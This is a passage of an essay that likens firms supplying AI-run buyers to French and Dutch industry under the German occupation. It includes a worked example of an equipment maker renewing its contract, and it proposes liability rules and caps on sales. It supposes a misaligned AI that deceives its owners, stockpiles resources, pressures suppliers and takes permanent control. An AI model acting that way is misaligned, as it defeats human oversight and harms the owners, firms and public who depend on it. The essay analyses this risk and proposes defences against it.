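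The survey counts firms that use AI, whether or not they depend on it. It includes both an office that drafts letters with a chatbot and a company that could not take an order without AI. Measuring dependence would require knowing how long a firm could operate if the service stopped and what it would cost to change supplier.

Orders connected with AI are easier to trace, especially in construction. Goldman Sachs economists, cited by Lichtenberg, estimate that building work exposed to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend since 2022 would predict. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, while specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800. Companies worldwide are spending more than a trillion dollars on AI this year.

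These contractors already have reason to want the boom to continue, but their position is still far from that of French industry under the occupation. Yearly US investment in AI hardware has risen by 2.1 percent of GDP since 2022, while France's payments to Germany were 37 percent of French GDP in 1941. More importantly, the companies that order data centres have human managers, who can be sued, persuaded or replaced.

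### The wartime pressures in an AI economy

The Germans could pressure French manufacturers through the rationing of materials. An AI system that ran cloud computing, payments or freight could pressure firms in a similar way without any troops. For now, competition among AI developers weakens this pressure, because a business could switch to another company's system if one proved dangerous. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the leading American developer has two rivals only a month behind it. Switching would not protect a business if all the leading systems were misaligned, or if its own customers would do business through only one of them.

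When suppliers compete, by contrast, a buyer loses little if one firm refuses, because it can easily find another. According to Gibbs, Christiano told his Toronto audience that the attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" already drives AI developers forward. Those developers' suppliers could reason the same way, and an automated buyer could ask a thousand of them for a price in the time a German procurement officer needed to visit one.

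Firms would also have better legal cover than any had in 1940. French managers could cite Vichy's approval, and Belgians could cite Galopin's doctrine, but all of them knew that the penal code punished aid to the enemy. A firm that sold transformers to a company run by software would be dealing with an ordinary paying customer. It would not obviously be breaking any law, and its accounts would show nothing unusual.

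Managers' expectations may matter most at the beginning. Jaffa's directors took their first German order when many Dutch businessmen expected Germany to dominate Europe for years. A manager who thinks AI will soon run most of the economy has a similar reason to secure a place in it early. Jedlička points out that such beliefs can help bring about what people expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their savings and ruin it. The result may persist even if people later change their minds. By 1943 a German defeat looked likely, but most French firms kept delivering.

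### A supplier renews its contract

Growing commitment helps explain why. In an invented example, a company makes electrical equipment for data centres. Materials and other costs that vary with output take 60 cents of every dollar of sales, leaving 40 cents towards fixed costs such as rent, loans and permanent staff. An AI system does all the purchasing for one of the company's customers. The company accepts a small one-year contract from this customer, then enlarges its plant to meet further orders and drops some older customers.

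| | First contract | Renewal three years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales to the automated buyer | $3 million | $12 million |
| Sales to other customers | $10 million | $8 million |
| Fixed costs | $4 million | $6 million |
| Yearly result if the company accepts | $1.2 million profit | $2.0 million profit |
| Yearly result if it refuses | breaks even | $2.8 million loss |

By the time of the renewal, the managers have read reports that the buyer's software deceives its owners and is stockpiling equipment for unexplained reasons. Refusing the first contract would have cost the company $1.2 million. Refusing the renewal would cost $4.8 million a year, turning a $2.0 million profit into a $2.8 million loss. With $4 million in reserve, the company would run out of money in about seventeen months unless it found new customers or dismissed staff.

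A competitor would probably take the order within weeks, so the managers could tell themselves that refusing would ruin the company and hardly delay the buyer. They might renew for one more year and start looking for other customers, which would be reasonable if they really looked. If they used the year to enlarge the plant again, they would resemble the French builders who were still expanding their German business in 1942.

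### Where the comparison fails

Germany needed French managers' knowledge of the factories, which gave the managers some room to bargain, delay and protect their staff. If AI becomes much better than people at almost everything, as Christiano thinks possible within a year, it will not need managers' knowledge. A human-run supplier would then have little to bargain with, and its cooperation would matter less to the outcome.

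AI would still need physical things for a time. The current building boom for AI uses a great deal of concrete, steel and skilled labour. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman count in which employers have attributed only 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, though this misses jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled. Nobody knows how long AI will depend on human builders and factories. Few firms will have to choose whether to serve an AI-dominated economy if that dependence lasts only months, but their choices could matter a great deal if it lasts ten years.

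A manager in 1940 also knew whom he was supplying. The Germans disguised some orders, but nobody could overlook the occupation. A supplier to an AI-run company might never learn that the AI had aims of its own. A supplier that didn't know would not be collaborating in Lemmes's sense, because it would not have chosen to help. It would be less to blame for that reason, but also more likely to keep supplying the company.

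Firms under occupation also faced force, which firms in an AI-dominated economy might not. Firms in northern France delivered far more of their output to Germany than firms in the south, where German troops arrived late. The two zones had different industries, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that commercial pressure alone would produce the same result. However, force does not explain the builders who could have refused safely and did not, or the buyers of Jewish-owned businesses, whom nobody threatened.

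The hope of liberation led some managers to hinder the Germans and many more to keep their plants running so they would be ready for peacetime. If a misaligned AI took control permanently, managers would have no later trial to fear, and in the ending Critch describes, no later market to preserve their plants for. A manager who understood this would have a much stronger reason to refuse than anyone had in 1940, when life under German domination still seemed bearable to many owners. His situation would also be closer to a true prisoner's dilemma than the Dutch builders' was, because all firms would lose if they all supplied the AI, whereas firms might have prospered under Germany. But this depends on his believing in the danger, and managers who need orders to keep their plants busy have a strong motive to doubt it.

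### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would be to follow a developer's business customers after an incident like the one in the British evaluation. The hypothesis would gain support if customers who accepted that the system was unsafe stayed because leaving was too expensive. It would look weaker if they changed supplier quickly or had paid for a spare system in advance. Customers who stayed because they thought the fault was minor or easily repaired would provide little evidence either way.

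Regulators could also collect figures that the Census survey lacks, such as the share of a firm's sales that goes to automated buyers and how long the firm would take to replace its main AI service. If that share rose while the number of alternatives shrank, firms would be closer to the position of French carmakers, who had almost no customers besides the Germans from the start. Evidence that robots could build and maintain data centres without human contractors would count against the hypothesis, because suppliers would no longer be needed.

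### Limits and liability agreed beforehand

Postwar punishment came too late to affect what firms had delivered, and it reached few of them. In Belgium about one economic case in 26 went to court. At those odds, a penalty would have to be about $125 million to outweigh the $4.8 million that the equipment maker in the example gains by renewing, and no company of its size could pay that. At the first contract, when refusing cost only $1.2 million, an even chance of a $2.4 million penalty would have been enough. Liability would therefore work best if it were clear and likely before firms became dependent, even if the penalties were modest.

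The law would also have to define which customers are forbidden, which was easy in 1940 but would be hard with AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, discusses corporations through which AI agents would hold assets. Courts could confiscate a misaligned agent's assets and dissolve its corporation. In response to the worry that these corporations would help a deceptive system gather resources, the study argues that without them such a system would gather resources less visibly. Suppliers could look up whom they were dealing with, and a court order would give them a definite date to stop supplying an agent.

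A limit on all suppliers could address the problem of a rival taking an order that one firm refuses. Governments might cap the share of its sales that a supplier of critical equipment may make to automated buyers. With a cap of 30 percent, the company in the example could have sold the buyer at most $3.4 million a year alongside its $8 million of other business, and could have stopped selling to it without going bankrupt. Galopin's rule against enlarging plants had a similar effect on paper, but he and his colleagues wrote their own rules and relaxed them within a year. Firms that profit from loopholes in a limit should therefore not draft it.

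Firms would also have to know the rules in advance, which Dutch companies did not in 1940. The large Dutch metal companies' joint refusal that year collapsed when a German officer threatened them all at once. A joint refusal would be much harder to break for an AI-run customer that could only take its business elsewhere.
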